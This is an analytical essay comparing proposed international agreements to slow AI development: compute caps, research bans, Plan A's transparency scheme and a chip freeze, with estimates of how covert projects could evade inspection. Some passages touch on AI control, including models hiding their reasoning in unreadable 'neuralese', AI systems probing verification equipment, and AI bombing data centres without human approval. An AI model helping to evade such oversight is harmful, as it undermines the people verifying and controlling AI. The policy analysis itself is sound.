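The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a compute limit to last much longer than the formula suggests for a project with hundreds of thousands of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculated that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors at a rapidly increasing pace.

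The estimates differ largely because they concern different dangers. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which supply 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. For a limit to hold against this project for ten years, R would have to be about 4 × 10^29 FLOP at g = 1.5, or 4 × 10^32 at g = 3. Those figures may be reasonable for superintelligence, but they are far above what a model might need to help design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The same limit could therefore delay superintelligence for a decade but barely delay a model somewhat more capable than today's.

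The forecasters also expect a small project to make slow progress. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open questions that shares the scenario's title, gives their best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies to experiments, the AI systems that do research, and training new models. Progress slows by less than ten times because the project keeps the models it has already trained, and because research speed falls by less than compute does. But a new algorithm helps only with training done after its discovery, so with a tenth of the compute, the project takes ten times longer to turn a better method into a better model.

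Larsen says most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. The estimate therefore depends on the disputed value of g, as well as on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments matter.

A limit also causes less delay if it starts late. In one run of the group's model, stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delays full automation by only about a year, because by then the companies would have most of the chips they needed.

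A covert project also progresses more slowly if it must make its own discoveries. With a thousandth of a leading company's experiment compute, it might do research at about 6% of the usual speed. If it had 1,000 H100s and no other source of new methods, the limit would last more than 60 years, rather than the four years it would last if the project could read everyone else's results. Governments relying on this slowness therefore have to keep other people's discoveries from reaching the project.

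Some algorithmic discoveries might be of little use to a project with few chips. If part of the usual threefold yearly gain comes from algorithms that depend on scale, and a cluster of fixed size improves only 1.8-fold a year, the limit on a project with 1,000 H100s lasts seven and a half years. This matters little for a project with a million hidden chips, which could use most of the methods that leading developers use.

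Chips also wear out, and a covert project might be unable to replace them. If a fraction d of them fails each year, the duration becomes

t = ln(R/L) / (ln(g) + ln(1 − d))

If 10% of the chips fail each year, the limit on 1,000 H100s lasts 4.4 years instead of four at g = 3, and nearly 15 years instead of 11 at g = 1.5. If g is below about 1.11, the chips fail faster than algorithms improve and the limit never expires. Chip failures therefore extend the limit only a little if research continues freely, but they could make it permanent if a research ban is very effective. The failure rate is uncertain, and a patient project could slow these losses by storing some chips unused or repairing its servers with parts from broken ones.

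If algorithms became 1.8 times as efficient and 10% of chips failed each year, 1,000 H100s would become sufficient after about nine years. These objections could plausibly double the simplest estimate for a small project. They would lengthen it much less if a limit left one government with hundreds of thousands of chips, since that government may already have enough compute.

### When ordinary computers become dangerous

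People disagree most about when monitoring would have to reach consumer machines. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. A government might conceivably enlist that many devices, but it could not do so in secret. The essay predicts that the total computing power of consumer devices will not double until the mid-2030s, unless AI causes an economic boom.

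Better algorithms could shrink that share much faster than growth in consumer hardware would. After five years at g = 3, a model as capable as today's frontier models would need 0.02 to 0.04% of the devices, compared with about 1% at g = 1.5. Someone would still have to make millions of slow, scattered machines work together, which may remain a greater obstacle than their total speed.

A single home computer avoids the problem of coordination. Suppose it has a tenth of the speed of an H100 and runs for a year. The table shows how long it would be before such a run could reach 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In the last column, the owner buys a new machine for the same money at the end of that wait, and the price of computing has fallen by 30% a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten cites for AI chips.

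| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Same computer | Computers also improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 38 years |
| 1.5 times | 34 years | 18 years |
| 3 times | 12 years | 9 years |
| 9 times | 6 years | 5 years |

The calculation overstates what the home computer could do, because the machine has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. It also assumes the yearly gains continue until one desktop does the work of about 800,000, but a given capability may require some minimum amount of compute.

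Some supporters of a halt believe consumer machines would stay safe for a century or more. They argue that governments could halt improvements in chips and algorithms before either became a problem, and that a law against publishing better training methods would deter most of the investment that progress depends on. A home computer would stay safe for a hundred years only if algorithms and chips together improved by less than about 15% a year. Critics think it more likely that within 10 to 15 years people could train models more capable than today's best on clusters too small to look like data centres, especially if someone makes a breakthrough.

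Both views are compatible with the formula, but they differ over whether governments can hold progress to a small fraction of its present speed for generations. The optimists have the better case if a ban permanently removes nearly all large-scale research, while the critics' estimate is closer if research merely becomes slower and more secretive. The optimists also have a fallback, which is to make all powerful chips run only approved programs, as many phones and game consoles already do. That would limit what owners can do with their computers without anyone having to monitor them, but manufacturers would have to build the restriction into new machines long before the old ones became dangerous.

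Forecasters have given the question little attention. On the prediction site Metaculus, Haiku (2025) asked, *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The 13 people who answered put the chance at 5%. A group this small is weak evidence, and their forecasts are also consistent with AGI arriving first on expensive hardware and spreading to cheap machines later.

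A limit might become unworkable well before home computers are a threat. Astral Codex Ten argues that this would happen once hardware a university might own is a threat, because anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers and neither side could trust the other's declarations. It predicts this within a few decades. If university hardware means 16 H100s and R is 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives eight years at g = 3 and 21 years at g = 1.5.

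### Limits defined by the time to a dangerous capability

Since a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable AI as algorithms improve, a treaty could instead specify the minimum time a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this approach, aiming to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. Under a September 2026 proposal for AI, governments would set limits so that a skilled and well-funded team, starting from what the agreement permits, would need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. The target is longer than Iran's because estimates for AI are less reliable. If the true time were a third of a three-year estimate, governments would still have a year.

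The formula gives the maximum number of leftover chips compatible with such a target. For a three-year limit with R at 10^27 FLOP, L must not exceed R/g^3.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Leftover H100s compatible with a three-year limit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 23,500 |
| 3 times | 2,900 |
| 9 times | 110 |

The highest and lowest numbers differ by a factor of more than 200, so governments that set a target in years would still have to argue about g. But such a target gives them a basis for adjusting the limits when their estimates change. If someone publishes a method that makes training much more efficient, they can restore the margin by lowering the thresholds, reducing the number of chips, or withdrawing the most capable models that the agreement had allowed. The proposal would even have companies destroy the weights of some existing models, because those models could help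 a violator do the remaining research.

The comparison with Iran is also misleading in one respect. A more capable AI model can speed up work on its successor, whereas having half of the enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not speed up enriching the rest. The last part of the progress toward the danger level may therefore take much less time than the first, and a government that sets the limit close to that level could have less time than it calculated.

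A government might also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. L would then include every chip in the country, and a run of 10^27 FLOP could take only weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this time may be too short as long as AI chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would nevertheless keep the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and they rely on the threat of enforcement to deter an open break.

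A limit may collapse for political reasons before technology makes it unworkable. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes, while the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026. A co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If that is right, a limit that could technically last 20 years should not be counted on for more than about ten.

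### Hardware restrictions that new algorithms defeat

Governments could also modify or inspect hardware so that it can run finished models but not train new ones efficiently. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer suggests that strict versions of these measures could hold for at least a year with today's methods. Clymer also thinks new algorithms might eventually defeat them, and could do so much sooner if AI systems do the research.

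This kind of failure would be more abrupt than the gradual expiry that the formula describes. The restrictions apply to declared chips, which would normally far outnumber hidden ones. If a country has 100 declared chips for every hidden one, a method that frees the declared chips for training increases the available compute as much as 4.2 years of threefold annual progress would. Inspectors would still know where the chips were, and could switch them off if they noticed the failure in time. A treaty that relies on modified hardware therefore needs someone to keep testing whether the restrictions work against the latest methods, and that testing is a form of the research the treaty would be meant to restrict.

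### Unused methods and catch-up growth

Developers may emerge from a limit with a stock of algorithmic improvements they could not use while it was in force, called an algorithmic overhang. The overhang is largest if an agreement stops all new training of advanced models but allows research to continue. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the first new model after a five-year limit could be trained 243 times more efficiently, and a few months of training would deliver five years of progress. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the intermediate models.

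A cap on the size of training runs leaves a smaller overhang, because developers can apply most improvements to the runs that remain legal. They could not use methods that help only at larger scale, and might not recognise the value of those methods, as happened with multi-query attention. If governments raised the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in one step, the extra compute alone would multiply the effective compute of the largest legal run by 100, and the scale-dependent methods would increase it further.

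Restricting research lets a limit on compute hold for longer and also reduces the overhang. On the assumptions used above, if research effort fell to 10% of its earlier level, the five-year gain would be a factor of between 1.7 and 5.7 instead of 243. But a ban would leave many discoveries unmade, and developers might make them unusually quickly once it ended.

How quickly algorithms could catch up after a freeze on compute depends on how quickly experiment compute recovers. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute is the only input to research. In the simple case, a five-year freeze leaves algorithmic efficiency at 6.5 times its starting level instead of 243 times, which is about 3.3 years behind the old trend. If chips have kept accumulating and experiment compute returns at once to its old trend, efficiency reaches 243 in about seven months, and a year after the freeze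 ends it is only four months behind. If experiment compute instead resumes its growth from the frozen level, efficiency takes another five years to reach 243, and the delay grows to about five years.

This evidence comes from a simple model. No government has imposed and then lifted a limit of this kind on AI, so nobody has observed how fast developers would catch up. After a long ban, many experienced researchers would have retired or changed careers, which would slow the recovery, while AI systems kept from before the ban could speed it up. Either way, governments have more control over the jump if they raise the cap in stages. Raising it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by tripling it each year would take 4.2 years, long enough to test each generation of models before allowing the next.

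## Which input to limit: the proposed agreements compared

Most people who design AI agreements accept that governments can check chips more easily than research, but they disagree about what to limit. Some would limit only chips and accept that the limit will expire. MIRI would also restrict research, even though it is harder to check. The AI Futures Project would publish the research and let AI improve mainly through additional chips, because governments can guard chips but not research. A fourth design would stop chip production and let algorithms improve slowly, because a large stock of chips would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

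### A limit on compute alone

If an agreement covers only compute, inspectors don't have to decide which ideas are dangerous. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a paper that accompanies the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes a simple version of such an agreement, which would ban AI research that uses a lot of compute. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit the sites. No company would have to give a rival government digital access to its clusters, so existing algorithms would stay private.

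The paper's assumption that nobody would discover new algorithms under such a ban is too optimistic, because about half of the innovations Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s.

Some supporters still expect a compute limit to last a long time. In the public discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant suggests restricting the supply of chips so heavily that research also slows, and guesses that this would often gain 15 to 30 years. If 1,000 H100s were hidden and the danger level were 10^27 FLOP, the limit would last 15 years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 34% a year, and 30 years only if they improved by no more than about 16%. The usual estimate is that they improve threefold each year.

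Whether a shortage of chips would slow research that much depends on how much research relies on experiments. In the simplest version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, if experiment compute were frozen, algorithms would take about 70 years to improve by the factor of 79 that the project needs. A project with 10,000 hidden chips would need only a factor of eight, which would take about six years. Both figures are optimistic because the model leaves out AI systems that do research.

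Another participant would dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print circuit patterns, and would disperse the engineers who know how to rebuild them. If the deal collapsed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to negotiate again. The participant trusts governments to control physical objects far more than to regulate algorithms.

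A member of the AI Futures Project's team replied that this might be as good as the group's own plan, but that scarcity would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips, which would have little strategic advantage while data centres were common, might take the lead once they had been destroyed. The participant answered that most chips break after about five years, and estimated that spies would have an over 70% chance of discovering such a project.

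The main objection to limiting compute alone is that algorithms keep improving until the remaining chips are enough to build the AI the cap was meant to prevent. A crude cap also slows safety research along with everything else. One of the AI Futures Project's authors estimates a 50% chance of a great future with a ten-year slowdown enforced only by strict compute caps, compared with 20% with no slowdown and 95% with a well-executed version of the group's own plan. These are personal guesses by someone who helped write that plan, but by these estimates a crude cap is still much better than nothing.

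Supporters can reply that a temporary limit is useful if governments prepare something better while it lasts. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a stopgap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Work on new capabilities could use at most 15% of a company's computing power, down from 64% in their example. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

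A company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would keep just under a quarter of its research compute. If ten times as much experiment compute makes research 2.5 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, algorithms would at first improve at about 56% of their former speed. The auditor would also have to decide whether an experiment served capabilities or safety. So even a compute rule can depend on a definition of research if it limits what the chips are used for.

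### Limits on compute and research together

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so a limit that expires after a few years would not be enough. They think nobody is close to solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a government that limits only one lets progress continue through the other. They agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say that preventing superintelligence requires limiting both.

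They worry about steady progress and sudden jumps, and also that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed. It would probably need far less compute, so inspecting data centres would offer little protection. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion has the same fear and cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes expects progress towards human-level AI to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

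Another participant thinks a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar figure, 88%. But their figure covers only progress within the present approach, so it is weak evidence about whether a different approach would need as many chips.

MIRI also favors stopping early because once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues judged that their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. AI systems have since taken over a growing share of research at the leading companies, so the same agreement would probably give less protection now.

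One objection to the combined agreement is that it relies on the weakest form of verification. Inspectors who cannot find hidden chips probably cannot find the research run on those chips either, so the two limits tend to fail together.

But a research ban can be useful even if inspectors never catch the most determined violator. Cutting research effort to a tenth would extend the four-year limit against 1,000 hidden H100s to between 13 and 40 years. This is a good argument as long as the ban stops most of the open research that a covert project could copy.

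A longer halt also has more time to collapse. One AI Futures Project author estimates that any agreement has a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, an agreement would have a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years intact. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that governments could end it early if they came to accept a shorter one. Scher and colleagues would build up the agreement in stages and suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success.

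The dispute over duration is largely about whether AI can do the safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligence safe might take humans hundreds or thousands of years, and wants many AI systems at about human level to do most of the work. Scher and colleagues doubt that early versions of these systems could solve the problem quickly, or that anyone could be confident they were trustworthy. If these doubts are right, allowing better models during a slowdown creates danger without much benefit, whereas a complete halt wastes the years when the agreement is most likely to hold if the AI Futures Project is right.

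### Plan A: more chips and public research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A. In its scenario, after a 2029 deal, the United States and China stop research that needs a lot of compute for about six months, then let AI improve under joint rules. AI matches the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and the two countries pause there to work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

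Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, most of the improvement in AI comes from additional chips, while the two governments restrict which algorithms companies may use. If AI has to improve during the slowdown, the plan favours doing so through chips because new algorithms are very hard to keep secret. People can memorise much of what makes an algorithm work, whereas a new data centre helps a covert project only if someone steals the chips or the models trained on them.

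Extra chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Many current models reason in readable text, which helps people notice dangerous plans. A model might reason more efficiently in internal numbers that people cannot read, a method often called neuralese. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute for the same result, a company with 100 times as many chips could avoid neuralese and still get ten times as much out of training as before.

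The plan's research policy is called total research transparency. Companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres, where American and Chinese auditors could see what the chips were doing. Nearly all code, methods and results would be public. Anyone could buy compute in these data centres and run experiments on the latest models, but model weights and some training data would stay inside. Separate data centres would run finished models for customers.

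To stop anyone from copying the weights over the network, the research data centres could send out only about one megabyte a second, and a public database would hold a copy of everything sent. At that rate, someone could copy out a 10-megabyte program in ten seconds, while a model with ten trillion weights, at one byte each, would take almost four months. Astral Codex Ten says such a theft would take decades, which would require a model of several hundred terabytes. For smaller models, security would depend on someone noticing stolen weights disguised as ordinary traffic.

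If declared laboratories did their research in the open, inspectors would not have to guess what they were hiding. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the research data centres ran only permitted algorithms. This resembles the review of training code, one of the most promising checks on research. Outside experts could also search the records, and a cheat could not predict what they would look for. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, considers transparency the central part of the plan because governments and independent researchers could examine the same evidence before deciding what to ban.

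Publication would also weaken the commercial race, since competitors could copy any improvement at once. But whoever used an improvement first might still profit, and researchers often want to publish anyway. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

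### How much would leak

The paper compares total transparency with two policies that are more secretive. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded area and release edited reports. Because they could still go home, they would probably leave with many algorithms memorized. Under algorithmic security, they would have to stay inside for a long time with almost no contact with the outside world.

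One of the plan's authors estimated how much of all AI progress a covert project could obtain under each policy.

| Policy | Algorithmic progress leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

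The first column of figures in the author's table must be the share leaked, although the table labels it as the share defended. The totals add up only if the figures are leaks, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the same figures as leaks. The totals assume that algorithms and training compute each contribute half of all progress. Under total transparency, that gives 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%.

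The same calculation shows why the authors prefer progress through chips. Under total transparency, about 21% of the progress would leak if compute supplied four-fifths of it, compared with about 56% if compute supplied one-fifth. The authors, who say they are not security experts, call these leak estimates very rough.

They accept the larger leak because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. The table's author estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is about to, in the first ten years, and uses a colleague's estimate of 50% for breakdown or serious decline over the same period. The author thinks a breakdown would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3, but breakdown is still the larger risk because it is 2.5 times as likely.

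If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 40%. The same author's 95% chance of a great future applies only if governments carry out the plan well and events follow the scenario. A fair comparison with MIRI's agreement would include each design's chance of failure.

Critics doubt that regulators could control algorithms even if they saw all the research. One participant in the discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about training data meant to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method.

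The critic thinks such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. That would turn a four-year limit into an eight-year one, a much smaller gain than MIRI hopes for from a research ban. The authors' best answer is that public research would let thousands of outside experts spot what an overworked agency missed. But the governments would still have to agree on a response before companies built the method into their models.

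Checking the chips would also become harder. To be sure no more than a million H100-equivalents were being used for prohibited work, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the scenario's initial stock, and for 99.995% if the stock grew 100-fold.

### The danger of stockpiled chips

A larger stock of chips would be especially dangerous if the deal collapsed. A compute overhang is a stock built up during a restriction that could speed up AI development abruptly once the restriction ended. Tom Davidson examines this danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, using the AI Futures Project's own numbers. Compute in the scenario grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year from 2030 to 2033. Over three years that is about two powers of ten, or 100 times. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

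speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute) = 5^2 = 25.

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, compute has grown by roughly another factor of 100 and the speed-up is 5^4, or about 600, so the same explosion would take less than a day.

These results depend heavily on the factor of five. Larsen gives a range of 3.5 to 8, which implies a speed-up of 12 to 64 times for a hundredfold increase in compute. The year would then shrink to between six days and a month. Even a month would leave governments little time to understand what was happening and respond.

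Published algorithms would add to the danger. Companies could study methods that the two governments had banned from use, and a government that broke the deal could apply them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a sudden attempt by a rival would be tempted to move first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone anyway has little reason to worry that the plan might make it happen sooner. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

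### Mutual destruction of data centres

Plan A addresses this problem by making the destruction of chips part of the deal. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada, close to the United States. The chips would stop working unless the rival government kept sending encrypted permission. If the deal broke down, each country would struggle to defend its distant data centres, but could destroy them as it withdrew so that the other could not seize them. Each would then fall back on a smaller stock of chips kept in storage, which would roughly restore the balance of power from before the deal.

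Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion took only days, it could be over before anyone noticed. The violator could also copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before losing the data centres. It might use millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the verification equipment, so Davidson suggests safeguards that would make AI systems everywhere refuse such work.

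A government that detects a violation might still be unable to destroy the chips quickly enough, because the violator could have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend the site. Davidson would therefore forbid countries to station forces near their own data centres. Other powers complicate the arrangement, because if China could reach some European data centres that the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

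Davidson's greatest doubt is whether governments would choose to carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because an attack would bring retaliation. Here the same fear would protect the violator, because a government that attacked its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because retaliation would leave it further behind the United States. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in storage. To stop the violator from soon rebuilding, the two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. Many governments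 would find that harder to accept than the original deal.

The paper responds that placing data centres close to the rival makes destruction quicker and a war over them less likely. With chips in storage, neither side would lose everything, and the two governments could add hardware that runs only safe models. These precautions are sensible, but they do not solve the problem of political will. A good plan for destroying the chips would be of little use if leaders hesitated for a week during an intelligence explosion.

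### Freezing chips and letting algorithms advance

Davidson would instead have governments ban the construction of AI data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. The stock of chips would not grow, so AI progress would surge less if the agreement collapsed. Factories and construction sites are also comparatively easy to check. But inspectors would still have to keep algorithms from advancing too quickly at the existing data centres.

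The argument for starting this way is that governments could change their minds more easily. If experience showed that better algorithms were too dangerous, they could build more chips, although that would take time. If they had begun with chips and then found they could not destroy them reliably, they would have to persuade powerful companies to give up much of their property.

Davidson concedes that algorithms, unlike chips, would probably leak to covert projects. Gains from compute are also probably safer, since companies can use them to keep a model's reasoning readable. The proposed remedies for leaks are better security, hardware designed to run the lawful algorithms especially well, and a preference for scale-dependent algorithms, which would help a project with few chips very little.

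The last remedy would work best against small groups. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A state project with a thousand hidden H100s could complete the larger run in less than a year and get the full benefit, but a small group with sixteen would need about 50 years.

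Plan A replies that algorithms are the wrong input to let grow, because they spread to covert projects and chips do not. Its own leak estimates weaken that argument. If all progress came from algorithms, it estimates that 67% would leak under total transparency but only 14% under algorithmic security, which is less than the 38% it accepts for its own proposal. Algorithmic security would require near-total secrecy, with almost no outside scrutiny of safety, and Plan A doubts that anyone could maintain it.

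Neither side is certain. Larsen suggests studying a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute, and notes that it might be easier to enforce. Davidson leans towards starting with algorithms but still thinks the basic logic of Plan A is sound. Governments should avoid building up chips if they think the deal is more likely to collapse, and avoid progress through algorithms if they think large covert projects are more likely. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, collapse is more likely, which supports Davidson's side more than the project's.

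### Critics who would not sign

Some people reject all of these designs. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed Plan A because they do not believe superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify an agreement. But someone who puts the chance close to zero has little reason to accept the drawbacks. MIRI's agreement, for instance, would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and America's technological lead.

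Other critics would rely on defences, such as more secure computer systems, and adapt as problems appear. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Even where defences would eventually work, attackers might have the advantage for a while.

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) attacks the economics of the AI Futures Project's scenario and suggests that one absurd premise can discredit the whole. The scenario does forecast extraordinary growth, with every citizen receiving a dividend worth $1.6 million in 2035. If that forecast were wrong, the case for guarding chips would still hold, but the political case would be weaker because the AI Futures Project counts on enormous wealth to make the slowdown acceptable.

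Another complaint is that the plan amounts to central planning. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* says that the authors prefer market methods where possible, such as a fixed total of permits that companies can trade, but admits that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to design this way. Companies can trade permits for chips because chips can be counted. There is no agreed unit of algorithmic progress, so officials would have to judge methods case by case.

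The most serious political objection concerns the balance of power. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features that would attract China would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Chinese companies would receive American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to China like containment. Better inspections would not resolve this, because the two governments disagree about who should be ahead as well as about whether the other is cheating.

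Davidson shares part of this worry. If Plan A collapsed and neither side destroyed its data centres, China would be in a much stronger position than today and might win the race that followed. Davidson fears that this could end in a global dictatorship, but still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI itself by more than it increases the danger of dictatorship. A freeze on chips would preserve more of America's advantage, which is why China would be less likely to accept it.

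*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes a more cautious approach, preparing for an agreement without committing to one. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They would develop verification technology now, give officials more information about automated research, and extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. If the danger passed a set threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. This avoids the greatest harms of acting too early, but chips continue to accumulate and algorithms to spread while governments wait.

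### The four designs side by side

The table compares the four agreements as their supporters describe them. The entries on what ends each agreement cover failure as well as any planned ending.

| Design | What inspectors must verify | What leaks | What accumulates | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | The number, location and use of chips | Any algorithm that researchers publish or that a project steals | Methods that developers cannot yet use at scale | Better algorithms make the leftover chips sufficient, or a stronger agreement replaces it |
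| MIRI's limits on both | Chips and their use, and research that people may conduct in secret | Older published methods, and new discoveries that escape the ban | Monitored chips, if production continues, and a smaller stock of unused methods | A covert project, an open violation or political collapse; by design, strong evidence that superintelligence would be safe |
| Plan A | The use of a rapidly growing stock of chips, and the algorithms that run on them | About 38% of all progress, including two-thirds of algorithmic progress | Chips, and published methods that governments have banned from use | Breakdown or a covert project; by design, safe superintelligence around 2040 |
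| Davidson's freeze on chips | That nobody builds new data centres or chip factories, and that algorithms advance slowly | Algorithms, unless secrecy or specialised hardware prevents it | Algorithmic knowledge, but few additional chips | Leaked algorithms make hidden chips sufficient, or governments decide to let chips grow |
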